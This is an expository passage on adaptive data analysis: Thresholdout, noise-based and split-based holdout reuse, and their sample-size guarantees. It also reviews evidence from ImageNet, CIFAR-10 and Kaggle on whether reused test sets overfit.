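Let μᵢ be the population average for query i and aᵢ the reply. Let Zᵢ be the number of queries, up to and including query i, whose training average is more than τ/2 from the population average. Dwork and colleagues set T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96·ln(4k/β)), and prove that

P(for some i ≤ k, Zᵢ < B and |aᵢ − μᵢ| ≥ τ) ≤ β

if the holdout contains enough independent data points. Up to a constant factor, enough means

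n ≥ (ln(k/β)/τ²) · min{B, √(B·ln(ln(k/β)/τ))}.

With probability at least 1 − β, every reply is within τ of the true value until the analyst has asked B queries that badly overfit the training set. The first factor, ln(k/β)/τ², is the amount of data needed for a fixed list of k queries. The second factor multiplies that amount to account for adaptivity, and it depends almost entirely on B.

The proof divides the tolerance among the possible errors. With τ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.075. The noise in the comparison is at most 0.0125 for all k queries, except with a small probability. Differential privacy keeps every holdout average within 0.0125 of its population average. A training average that Thresholdout returns is therefore at most 0.075 + 0.0125 + 0.0125 = 0.1 from its population average. For a noisy holdout average, the error is at most about 0.015.

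By the same arithmetic, a query always uses some of the budget if its training average is off from the truth by more than 0.1, and never does if the average is within 0.05. Between these limits, whether it does depends on the sample and the noise.

### Why most queries are almost free

If one data point in the holdout changes, the gap for each query moves by at most 1/n. Consider a run of queries that all receive the training average as their reply. The changed holdout would give the same replies if the noisy threshold were 1/n higher, however long the run is. The threshold's noise has an average size of 2σ, so raising the threshold by 1/n changes the probability of these replies by a factor of at most e^(1/(2σn)). The whole run therefore adds only 1/(2σn) to ε, the measure of privacy loss.

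When a gap exceeds the threshold, the comparison adds another 1/(2σn), and the noisy holdout average adds 1/(σn). Each unit of budget therefore adds 2/(σn) to the privacy loss, including the run of queries before it. The total privacy loss is at most 2B/(σn), which does not depend on k. If the analyst accepts a small positive δ, adaptive composition gives a bound that grows with √B instead of B. Dwork and colleagues took this method from research on privacy, where it is known as the sparse vector technique.

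The number of queries still affects the sample size, but only through logarithms. With more queries, the largest noise value is likely to be larger, so σ has to be smaller. The union bound also has to cover more averages.

At a fixed tolerance, and ignoring the smallest logarithmic factor, the theorem allows ln k times √B to be about as large as n. If B stays constant, the number of queries k can grow exponentially with the holdout size n. If B grows in proportion to n, ln k can grow in proportion to √n. As B approaches n², the theorem allows hardly any further queries.

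However, for τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the proof's constants make the √B version of the bound smaller than the linear version only when B is in the tens of thousands. Below that, the amount of data required grows in proportion to B, as it does for SparseValidate. For a small budget, Thresholdout's main advantage over SparseValidate is that it returns a corrected value when a query overfits.

This doesn't contradict Steinke and Ullman's limit of about n² queries, which applies to computationally efficient mechanisms that must answer every query accurately. Thresholdout can stop answering when its budget runs out. An attacker could use the replies to build queries on which the training average is badly wrong, but each such query would use up part of the budget.

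### The experiment with pure noise

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data that contained nothing to discover. They generated 10,000 data points for training and 10,000 for the holdout. Each point had 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution and a label, −1 or 1, chosen at random. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst followed a common procedure:

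1. Calculate the correlation of each attribute with the label, on both datasets.
2. Keep the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard error.
3. Of these, select up to 500 with the strongest correlations on the training set.
4. Reverse the attributes that have negative correlations, add up all the selected attributes, and predict the label from the sign of the sum.

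With an ordinary holdout and 500 attributes, the classifier's reported accuracy averaged more than 63% across 100 runs. Its accuracy on the training set was the same, so the analyst could not have discovered the error by comparing the two scores. Only testing on fresh data showed that the true accuracy was 50%.

The 63% accuracy results from the selection. About 5% of pure-noise attributes pass step 2 by chance, which is about 503 of the 10,000, so the classifier uses nearly all of those that pass. Their correlations with the holdout labels have an average size of about 0.015. Across 500 attributes, these correlations shift the sum by about 7.6 towards the correct label. The sum has a standard deviation of √500, or about 22.4, so the shift is about 0.34 standard deviations and the prediction is correct about 63% of the time.

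The researchers then let the analyst access the holdout only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04 and a noise level of 0.01. The reported accuracy was now close to 50%, according to KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015).

Thresholdout prevented the overfitting because it revealed little about individual attributes. For a pure-noise attribute, the difference between the two correlations has a standard deviation of 0.014. Before Thresholdout adds noise, this difference exceeds the threshold of 0.04 for about 47 of the 10,000 attributes. For nearly all the others, Thresholdout returns the training correlation, so the holdout has little influence on which attributes the analyst selects. A classifier built from the 500 strongest training correlations would score about 70% on the training set but about 50% on the holdout. That gap is far above the threshold, so Thresholdout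 returns the noisy holdout score.

In a second experiment, the researchers made 20 of the attributes weakly informative by shifting their averages by 0.06 in the direction of the label. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier and did not overfit.

By the same kind of calculation, a classifier in the second experiment that uses only the 20 informative attributes has a true accuracy of about 61%. Adding 480 noise attributes lowers the true accuracy to about 52%, but its accuracy on an ordinary holdout would be about 65%. An analyst who trusted the ordinary holdout would therefore choose the worse classifier.

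### How far the experiment supports the theorem

The experiment used a different algorithm from the one the theorem covers. Dwork and colleagues state that they set the threshold and noise lower than the proof requires. They also used normal noise instead of Laplace noise. In their shorter overview, they add that similar guarantees often hold for mechanisms with normal noise, but not for theirs.

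De Stefani and Upfal (2019), in *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level*, call the published graphs an idealised illustration. They point out that at that sample size, the theorem's limit on the probability of an error is not even below 1. They also report that the results depend heavily on a preprocessing step that the code applies to both datasets but the original paper does not discuss. They calculate that the theorem would require about 3.7 million holdout points for just ten queries with B = 1 and a tolerance of 0.05.

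The experiment is still good evidence that limiting feedback can stop this kind of overfitting, but it does not show that a holdout of 10,000 points is safe against other analysts or procedures.

De Stefani and Upfal propose an alternative called RadaBound, which returns exact holdout averages and stops when it can no longer guarantee their accuracy. To decide when to stop, it measures how closely the queries so far can match random patterns of plus and minus signs. They report that 4,000 holdout points were enough in their simulations, nearly a thousand times fewer than the theorem about Thresholdout requires. They did not run Thresholdout, so this compares RadaBound's performance with a worst-case bound.

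The majority vote of random guessers is a counterexample to RadaBound's guarantee. With 1,000 guessers and 9,900 holdout points, the vote's score is off by 0.1, but RadaBound would return it as accurate to within 0.08, with 95% confidence. The vote fits the holdout's labels, but it matches random signs no better than an ordinary query does, so the stopping rule does not detect the problem. RadaBound is therefore not a safe replacement when the analyst can combine earlier results this way.

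### What goes wrong in use

Thresholdout works well only if the training averages are usually close to the truth. Many modern models fit their training data almost perfectly. If a model scores 100% on the training set and 80% on new data, asking for its accuracy uses one unit of budget. If every version of the model has a gap this large, a budget of ten allows only ten evaluations.

A small training set causes the same problem even without overfitting. Suppose the true average for a query is 0.5 and the training set has 100 points. About 13% of such queries would use up budget by chance, because their training averages would differ from 0.5 by more than 0.075, the threshold for τ = 0.1.

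The analyst can reduce this waste by supplying better estimates. Dwork and colleagues note that the theorem does not require the estimates to come from a training set, so the analyst could fit models on one dataset and use their scores on a separate validation set as the estimates. If repeated tuning then overfits the validation set, Thresholdout will detect it. A one-sided version uses up budget only for errors in the direction that matters, such as when a model looks better on the training set than it really is.

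De Stefani and Upfal object that the analyst has to choose both the number of queries k and the budget B before starting. Planning for a million queries instead of 1,000 requires only about 60% more data at β = 0.05, but doubling a small budget doubles the data required. B is also harder to predict, because it depends on how often the analyst's future ideas will fail. If the budget is too small, it runs out in the middle of the project and the analyst needs new holdout data.

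Teams that use the same holdout share its budget. One careless team can use it up for everyone, and a hostile participant could do so deliberately. For public leaderboards, Hardt recommends the Ladder, which he says gives better accuracy for that purpose.

Thresholdout also hides small improvements. In the experiment, a reply could be off by up to 0.04 whenever the two averages were within 0.04 of each other. A developer who wants to know whether a change raised accuracy by half a percentage point may receive only the training scores for both versions.

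The guarantee also requires keeping the holdout away from the analyst. An analyst who can open the file can calculate exact averages or study the individual cases that a model got wrong, and Thresholdout cannot account for what they learn. A company needs a separate person or a secure server to run the algorithm. Similarly, FDA guidance quoted by Innolitics, a consultancy, advises medical software developers to control their staff's access to the results for individual cases and subpopulations if they want the agency to consider reused test data. They may need a "firewall" to do so. According to Innolitics, engineers at many startups have direct access to the test data, and nobody records when or why they use it. The FDA may then ask for a new test set, which can cost $100,000 to $500,000.

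### Who uses it?

Documented use of Thresholdout in real projects appears to be rare, though the idea has drawn interest in medicine, where test data are scarce. *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics*, a review of research that links genes to the effects of radiation treatment, calls the reusable holdout an "intriguing solution" because most projects cannot set aside several test sets. The review recommends considering the method but does not report using it.

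Medical algorithms that change after their release make the problem more pressing. Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk explain in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (2018) that developers can use newly gathered data to improve an algorithm, but should ideally evaluate each new version on a new, independent test set. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues from the University of California, San Francisco and the FDA looked for a method that works with the smaller test sets common in medicine. They decided against adding noise because existing methods with theoretical guarantees require "immensely large datasets".

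Under this procedure, the developer learns only whether each modification has been approved. For ten modifications and α = 0.05, a Bonferroni correction over every test that these answers could lead to would use a level of about 0.00005 per test.

Feng and colleagues reduce this problem in three ways. They give larger shares of α to the sequences of approvals that the developer considers most likely. When a modification is approved, its share passes to later tests, as in Holm's method. They also account for the strong correlation between successive versions of the same algorithm. In one of their procedures, the developer specifies in advance how the algorithm might be updated if the test set gave no feedback. The procedure gains more power when the real modifications are closer to these hypothetical ones. In their experiments, the new methods controlled the error rate and approved substantially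 more of the beneficial modifications than earlier methods.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) cites the reusable holdout but avoids reusing test data. It requires each proposed update to be final before anyone collects a fresh sample to test it. It then uses the union bound to divide the error allowance among the updates and the performance measures.

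## When do adaptive methods need less data than a Bonferroni correction?

Adaptive methods never need less data than a Bonferroni correction for the same k tests on the same data. A guarantee that holds for every analyst also holds for one who writes down all k queries beforehand and ignores the answers. The best method for a fixed list of k queries therefore never needs more data than the best adaptive method.

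An adaptive method can need less data than a Bonferroni correction only when the analyst can't name the k queries in advance. The correction then has to cover every query that any sample might have suggested, and that list can contain far more than k queries. But the data the correction requires grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so the list often has to be extremely long before an adaptive method needs less.

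All of this concerns reusing one dataset. Adaptive Learn-then-Test saves data differently, by using early results to decide which observations to collect.

### When k choices lead to 2ᵏ tests

Suppose an analyst makes k decisions before calculating a final average, and each decision depends on a yes-or-no answer from the data. One might be whether to analyse men and women separately. Different samples can then lead to 2ᵏ different final queries. Applying Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to all of them gives

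n ≥ (k·ln 2 + ln(2/β))/(2τ²).

With a tolerance τ of 0.1 and a failure probability β of 0.05, ten decisions require about 531 data points, almost exactly as many as 1,000 fixed queries. Twenty decisions require 878 points. For a hypothesis test at α = 0.05 with 80% power, a final test after ten decisions needs about three times as much data as a single fixed test, and one after 1,000 decisions needs about 184 times as much.

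These figures are valid only if the answers behind the decisions are yes or no. An analyst who studies a scatter plot learns much more than one bit and could then choose among far more than two next steps.

If only the final result needs a guarantee, an untouched holdout needs less data than a Bonferroni correction once the analyst makes six or more decisions. Exploring one half of the data and estimating one average on the other half takes 2 × 185 = 370 points. A Bonferroni correction over all the paths on the full dataset takes 358 points for five decisions and 392 for six. With the holdout, however, the analyst makes those decisions using only half the data.

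Sometimes it is manageable to list every possible query, even when the analyst can explore without restrictions. Suppose each record has ten yes-or-no columns, so there are 1,024 possible records. A query that assigns 0 or 1 to each possible record selects a subset of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such queries. About 35,700 data points are enough to put all their sample averages within 0.1 of the truth at once. Queries that also take values between 0 and 1 are then just as accurate, because their error can't exceed the largest error among the queries that take only 0 and 1.

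With this much data, the analyst can read every record and ask any number of questions. Dwork and colleagues state the general principle that if the sample is large enough to guarantee accuracy for a whole class of functions, it does not matter whether the analyst chooses among them adaptively. The required sample grows from about 1,300 points for five columns to 36 million for twenty, so the approach works only for very simple records.

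### Sample sizes when every query gets an answer

Most datasets have too many columns for this, and many analysts want an accurate number for every query. The table compares the main methods at τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05. The figures for Gaussian noise and Thresholdout are calculated from the theorems of Rogers and colleagues and Dwork and colleagues, and the others follow from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. For Thresholdout, B is the number of corrected answers it may give before it stops.

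| Method | Data required | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | ln(2k/β)/(2τ²) | 415 | 530 | 645 |
| Yes-or-no answers, covering every path | (k·ln 2 + ln(2/β))/(2τ²) | 3,650 | 34,800 | 347,000 |
| Gaussian noise | order √k/τ², ignoring logarithms | 33,000 | 103,000 | 341,000 |
| Rounded answers | order k/τ², ignoring logarithms | 24,100 | 241,000 | 2.4 million |
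| A fresh part for each query | k·ln(2k/β)/(2τ²) | 41,500 | 530,000 | 6.4 million |
| Thresholdout with B = 1 (holdout only) | 1,536·B·ln(4k/β)/τ² | 1.4 million | 1.7 million | 2.1 million |

The figures for noise come from a theorem about normal noise with standard deviation 1/(n√(2ρ)), where a smaller ρ means more noise. Rogers and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, all k answers are within

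τ = √(m/(2nβ)) + √(ln(4k/β)/ρ)/(2n)

of their population averages. Here m is the smallest value of (2ρkn − ln(1 − λ))/λ for any λ between 0 and 1. The first term limits the overfitting and the second limits the largest noise value. For 1,000 queries, the best compromise is a standard deviation of about 0.02. With 103,000 data points, overfitting then uses up to 0.053 of the tolerance and noise up to 0.047.

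Thresholdout's large constant comes from its proof, which leaves only an eighth of τ for sampling error and uses very little noise. For 1,000 queries, the noise in a corrected answer has an average size of about 0.00009, which is enough to hide individual data points only in a very large holdout. Dwork and colleagues say they do not intend these settings for direct use. With the same k and B, SparseValidate needs only 876 points, but it gives no corrected values.

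### Where one method overtakes another

Adding Gaussian noise to the answers needs less data than splitting the data into a fresh part for each query once there are more than about 70 queries. Rounding the answers needs less data than splitting from the third query on, so it is the better comparison for noise. At about 180 queries, noise and rounding both need roughly 44,000 points, and beyond that noise needs less. If yes-or-no answers are enough, covering every path needs less data than noise up to about 9,600 queries.

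Thresholdout with B = 1 needs less data than splitting beyond about 3,250 queries. Rounding needs less than splitting beyond about 8,500, and Gaussian noise only beyond about 510,000. Thresholdout is allowed to stop answering after a single query that badly overfits the training set, whereas the other methods have to answer all k queries.

These crossing points hardly depend on the tolerance τ. Every method in the table needs data in proportion to 1/τ², apart from rounding, which needs a finer grid when τ is smaller.

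Converting each sample size into the number of fixed queries it could cover shows why some methods need less data than others. The 103,000 points that adding noise requires for 1,000 adaptive queries would also be enough for a fixed list of about 10⁸⁹⁷ queries. A thousand yes-or-no answers can lead to only about 10³⁰¹ possible queries, so listing them all needs less data than adding noise. Adding noise needs less data than rounding when each answer has 50 possible values, because a thousand such answers can lead to about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ queries.

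The best theorem for noise depends on how reliable the answers must be. The theorem of Jung and colleagues requires about 270,000 points for 1,000 queries at β = 0.05. By that theorem, noise would need fewer points than splitting beyond about 300 queries, and fewer than rounding beyond about 1,300. The older "monitor" proof requires about 700,000 points, more than splitting needs, even after Rogers and colleagues optimised its constants.

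The theorem of Rogers and colleagues requires fewer data points than Jung's at β = 0.05, but its requirement becomes large when β is small. Its proof first bounds the average squared error and then uses Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability of a large error, which introduces the factor 1/√β. At β = 0.005, it requires about 395,000 points for 1,000 queries, while Jung's requires about 340,000.

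Better proofs could lower these data requirements further, but probably not to the level of a fixed list. Rogers and colleagues attacked the Gaussian mechanism on 5,000 data points with a final query similar to the majority vote of random guessers. For up to 50,000 queries, the typical error they caused was within a factor of 2.5 of their proven limit. The data required grows with the inverse square of the error, so even a perfect analysis of typical error could reduce it only about sixfold. For Thresholdout, the gap between the proven limit and the worst attack they found was much larger and grew with k, so Thresholdout may need far less data than the table shows.

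### Guess and Check

All these guarantees have to hold against an analyst who is trying to overfit. Most analysts are not, and Rogers and colleagues designed a procedure called Guess and Check to take advantage of this:

1. Divide the data at random into a guess set and a holdout.
2. For each query, use any method to propose an answer and a tolerance from the guess set.
3. Calculate the average on the holdout, along with a margin for its sampling error. The union bound over all the transcripts that could have led to this query determines the margin.
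4. If the guess is close enough to the holdout average, release it. "Close enough" means that the distance between them plus the margin is at most the proposed tolerance.
5. Otherwise, release the holdout average, rounded coarsely enough to reveal little but finely enough to meet the tolerance. Count this as a failure and use larger margins from then on.

A guess that passes is within its tolerance of the truth however the analyst produced it, even if it came from a method that works well in practice but that nobody can analyse. The procedure resembles Thresholdout, but it provides a tolerance with every answer, and the analyst does not have to choose the number of queries or failures beforehand. As in alpha-spending, each successive query or failure gets a smaller share of β.

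The margin grows slowly if most guesses pass. Suppose the analyst wants a tolerance of 0.1 and can accept a margin of 0.05 at the 1,000th query. By the simplest version of the formula, the holdout needs about 3,700 points if no guess has failed, 5,900 after one failure and 13,000 after five. The guess set needs additional points, but the total can still be well below the 103,000 that noise alone requires.

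Rogers and colleagues tested the procedure with up to 40,000 queries. Most were random and did not depend on earlier answers. At every perfect square (the 4th query, the 9th, the 16th and so on), their simulated analyst combined the earlier answers into a query designed to overfit. They counted how many queries each method could answer while still guaranteeing the required tolerance, and averaged the counts over 20 runs.

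Guess and Check answered about 100 times as many queries as the best worst-case theorem for noise allowed when it used noisy answers as its guesses. It also did better than splitting and rounding on datasets of 2,000 points or more. By the rounding formula, 2,000 points are enough for only about eight queries at a tolerance of 0.1.

With at least 8,000 data points, Guess and Check could answer close to 100 times as many queries using guesses from Thresholdout as it could using guesses from the Gaussian mechanism. Thresholdout's own theorem gives no guarantee at that sample size. Guess and Check can therefore certify the answers of a method that performs well in practice but has weak proven guarantees.

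Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.005 made almost no difference to the number of queries. A sharper version of the check allowed many more queries when the true averages were close to 0 or 1, as they are for a classifier that is usually right. For averages of 0.9, it eventually allowed almost 100 times as many as the simple version.

The analyst can also let the tolerance grow when guesses fail. In a run with 30,000 data points, the tolerance started at 0.06 and increased by 40% after each failure, up to 0.17. Four of the 40,000 guesses failed, and the guaranteed tolerance was almost always less than twice the largest actual error.

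The answers are valid however the analyst behaves, but the analyst's behaviour affects how many useful answers a method gives. Only about 200 of the 40,000 queries were designed to overfit, and Rogers and colleagues tuned each method's settings for this pattern of queries. An analyst whose ideas overfit more often would cause more failures and have to accept larger tolerances sooner. No formula gives the required sample size beforehand, so a team planning a study can't use these results to calculate how much data it needs.

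### Counting rounds of adaptivity

If the analyst knows where each round of queries ends, splitting the data by round requires at most 530·r points for r rounds and 1,000 queries in total. Adding Gaussian noise requires fewer points only if there are more than about 195 rounds.

With a million queries, each part needs 876 points, while adding noise requires about 3.8 million in total. Adding noise therefore requires less data only after about 4,400 rounds. A comparison that ignores constants would put the figure at about 70. Few projects in which a person studies the results between rounds will reach 4,400 rounds. An automated search could, since each step of an optimisation algorithm may depend on the one before.

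Liu and colleagues quote a general bound on the error for r rounds, of order r·√(log k/n). By this bound, the data required grows like r², so doubling the number of rounds quadruples it. If the data is split by round, doubling the rounds only doubles the data required. The number of rounds is therefore useful to know, but it can be hard to tell from a long program. A loop that runs 1,000 queries may have one round or 1,000, depending on whether each query uses the previous answer.

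Liu and colleagues' tool AdaptFun estimates the number of rounds by examining the program before it runs. It builds a graph of which variables can influence which others, and calculates how often each command can run. It then finds the largest number of queries that can lie on a single chain of influence. For a program that measures k correlations and combines them into one classifier, AdaptFun correctly reports k + 1 queries in two rounds.

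The estimate can be too high but never too low. In one test program, two branches of a loop ran on alternate passes. AdaptFun did not detect this and counted both branches on every pass, so its estimate was roughly twice the true number of rounds. Its estimates were tight for most of the 25 test programs.

Speed was a bigger problem. AdaptFun took just over a second on a 502-line program but about 85 minutes on a 46-line one, and it could not finish three programs with complicated nested loops. A faster, less precise version handled those three.

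Liu and colleagues also used the estimate to choose a method. Their rule compares √k with r·√(log k). It selects splitting if √k is much larger, noise if r·√(log k) is much larger, and Thresholdout if the two are close. They tested the rule on 17 data analysis programs at two sizes and report that it chose the method with the smallest error in most cases.

For the two-round program at the larger size, splitting reduced the typical error from 0.050 to 0.028, adding noise reduced it to 0.031, and Thresholdout reduced it to 0.040. For a logistic regression with many rounds, adding noise reduced the error from 0.216 to 0.014, while the other two methods hardly helped. In another program, no method made a real difference.

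The rule is less suitable for an analyst who needs a guarantee. For 1,000 queries, the two quantities it compares are equal at about 12 rounds, so an analyst following it would add noise at 50 rounds. But at 50 rounds, splitting the data by round guarantees a tolerance of 0.1 with 26,500 points, about a quarter of what noise requires. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is rough because it leaves out the constants. Their tests measured actual errors on generated data, which can be much smaller than the errors a theorem must allow for.

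### Which method to use

The best choice depends on what the analyst knows about the project before it starts. All sample sizes below are for τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05.

| Situation | Method | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst can describe every query or decision beforehand | Fixed list, including all possible paths | 530 for 1,000 queries; 878 for 20 yes-or-no decisions |
| Only the final result needs a guarantee | One untouched holdout | 185, plus the data for exploring |
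| The work has a few clear rounds | A fresh part for each round | 530 per round for 1,000 queries |
| Pass or fail is enough, and the work stops at the first pass | Generic Holdout | 530 for up to 1,000 attempts |
| The analyst's own estimates are usually right | SparseValidate, or Guess and Check if the analyst needs corrected values | 2,257 for SparseValidate with 1,000 queries and B = 5; no fixed number for Guess and Check |
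| Hundreds of queries depend on one another, and each needs a number | Gaussian noise | 103,000 for 1,000 queries |

A dataset of 10,000 points is enough for any of the first five situations but not for the last. At that size, rounding can guarantee about 41 adaptive answers to within 0.1, while adding noise can guarantee fewer than ten. An analyst with this little data gains more from asking for less information, or from grouping queries into rounds, than from adding noise.

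Adding noise to the answers becomes a good option for organisations with millions of records. With ten million records, it guarantees 1,000 adaptive answers to within about 0.01. Splitting the data into a fresh part for each query would guarantee them to within about 0.023. If the queries were fixed in advance, a Bonferroni correction would guarantee them to within about 0.0007. The tolerance with noise is more than ten times wider than that, but one percentage point may be good enough.

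The hardest case is a family of tests that nobody can list, on data that people have already explored freely. Adding noise, rounding results or giving only pass/fail answers can't undo what someone has already learned from the raw records. Unless the records are simple enough for a correction to cover every possible query, the analyst needs data that had no influence on the hypothesis. For a single final estimate, 185 new data points are enough to provide a guarantee that correcting the old analysis can't.

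## Have real machine-learning test sets worn out through reuse?

The large public test sets that researchers have checked wore out far less than they could have in the worst case. Developers reused them for years and adjusted their models in response to exact scores, yet the scores remained a good guide to which models were better. Small test sets are less reliable, and AI agents overfit easily when they can read the evaluation data.

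In the worst case, by the majority-vote calculation, an attacker who sees the exact scores of 5,000 random classifiers on 50,000 points with two possible labels can build a classifier that scores ten percentage points above its true accuracy. ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 photographs, and Feldman and colleagues think researchers have probably run thousands of queries on it. Dwork and colleagues expected such reuse to do damage, and cited Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting.

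### Two rebuilt test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of very small photographs. They returned to the original image sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Developers had never seen these images, so they could not have adapted their models to them.

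Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images. To separate the possible causes, let A be a model's true accuracy on the population behind the original test set, and A′ its true accuracy on the population behind the new one. Then

original score − new score = (original score − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − new score).

The first bracket includes any overfitting from reuse. The second is the effect of shifted data, such as harder images. The third is sampling error on the new test set, which is only about one percentage point for 10,000 images.

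The best models tended to lose less accuracy than the weaker ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If reuse were the main cause of the losses, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had years of feedback from the old test set.

| Model | Original score | New score | Drop in points | Drop on the normal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
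| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. Part of this pattern comes from the percentage scale, since a small increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points for a classifier at 98% than for one at 86%. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. An accuracy of a corresponds to the value x for which Φ(x) = a, and making every image harder by the same amount lowers x equally for all classifiers.

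The last column of the table shows the results of this conversion. On CIFAR-10, the best model and the old method lost the same amount, as they would if the new images were simply harder. On ImageNet, the best model lost slightly more than AlexNet, a difference equivalent to about 1.5 points of accuracy. A little extra overfitting could explain this, but so could a wider spread of difficulty in the new images.

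Recht and colleagues also showed that their choice of images could change the scores by more than the drop itself. They had asked at least ten crowd workers whether each candidate image showed its intended class. When they matched the share of "yes" votes to that of the original ImageNet images, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. When they took the images with the most "yes" votes in each class, it rose by 2.1 points. Both sets came from the same pool and had correct labels.

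None of this rules out a constant loss, because if reuse had raised every model's original score by the same amount, the newer models would look no worse than the older ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a bias in how the new ImageNet set was built, which leaves less room for such a loss. With few votes per image, some confusing images got a high share of "yes" votes by luck. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out many confusing images, but the new pool still contained them, so matching the vote shares let in images that were harder than their votes suggested. The same kind of selection inflates the top score on a leaderboard.

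Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per image. Workers recognised the intended class 85.2% of the time in the original images and 80.7% of the time in the new ones. After the researchers corrected for the bias, an estimated 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points. Those 3.6 points include any effect of adaptive overfitting, along with the effects of every other difference between the two sets of images.

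### Competitions with a hidden second test set

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of shifted data because the public and private leaderboards usually use random parts of the same test set. Participants see only their public scores until the competition ends, so a large gap between the two scores suggests overfitting to the public part.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. The largest competition that used accuracy as its metric had 35,247 submissions and a public test set of 249,344 items. With that many queries, a majority-vote attack could inflate a two-class score by about 12 percentage points. If the submissions had been a fixed list, the union bound would have put every score within about half a percentage point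 of the submission's true accuracy. The actual public and private scores were almost equal, even among the top 10% of submissions.

In 29 of the study's 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was between −2 and +2 points, and the gaps were roughly symmetric around zero. Of the other five, one had a split that was not random. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they came from the brain recordings of only seven people. The remaining three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 items.

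Some overfitting probably occurred. In one large competition, the public scores of the top submissions were about one point too high. In many competitions, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would produce under a simple model, especially among the top submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

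Individual teams can still hurt their own results by tuning to the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition in particle physics with nearly 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score, and it finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the private one.

Kaggle participants have a reason to distrust their public scores because they know the private scores will decide the result, but researchers who publish scores from a reused benchmark have no such reason. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that tuning on the test set is common, and that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison this way.

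### Why the worst case did not happen

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, point to models' tendency to make the same mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. That figure would have been 62% if the models had the same accuracies but made mistakes independently.

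This similarity allows a tighter union bound. Let Dᵢ be the amount by which model i's score differs from its true accuracy in one chosen direction. For any t of at least zero,

P(some Dᵢ ≥ ε) ≤ P(D₁ ≥ ε − t) + the sum over i ≥ 2 of P(Dᵢ ≥ ε and D₁ < ε − t).

Each model after the first adds only the probability that it has a large error and the first model does not, instead of its full probability of a large error. If the two models nearly always agree, the added probability is small.

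Even the ordinary bound allows many fixed models. Suppose every model has a true accuracy of 75.6%, the average for the 66 models, and we want all scores on 50,000 images to be within one percentage point of the true accuracy with 95% probability. Hoeffding's inequality allows about 550 models, but the exact binomial calculation allows 257,397. The similarity bound allows about four times as many as the binomial calculation. Under the stronger assumption that all models get the same easy images right and make independent mistakes on the rest, the number rises to about 100 million.

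These gains matter less when the models are adaptive. Since 257,397 is about 2¹⁸, the ordinary bound covers every model that could follow from 18 yes-or-no answers. A fourfold increase covers two more answers, and 100 million models cover about 26. Researchers have seen thousands of exact scores, each revealing more than a yes or no. Mania and colleagues prove a better adaptive bound, but it requires every model the analyst might have submitted to be similar to one in a small set. They found high similarity in one automated search on CIFAR-10, where the 20 best candidates agreed on 97.6% of images. Nobody can list the models that a whole research community would have submitted if the test results had been different.

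Having many classes also makes an attack harder, because a wrong answer does not reveal which of the other labels is right. Feldman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, using a model that was already about 75% accurate to guide their attacks. Their best attack considered only the labels that the model ranked highest for each image. After 5,000 queries, it inflated the score by about three points, compared with ten for the two-class majority vote. An honest researcher is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident. But the number of classes cannot explain why two-class competitions also held up.

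Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, consider how much analysts remember. They represent an analyst's knowledge as a list of numbers that changes with each answer. An analyst is "progressive" if any difference between two possible states of knowledge shrinks by a factor of at least λ at each step, where λ is below 1. Old answers then fade until they no longer affect the next query. For t queries, the error is of order

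√(K·log t/n), where K = log(1/(1 − λ))/log(1/λ),

apart from smaller factors. K works like a number of recent answers that still matter. It is 1 for λ = 0.5, about 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 460 for λ = 0.99. If λ stays fixed, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, as it does for a fixed list.

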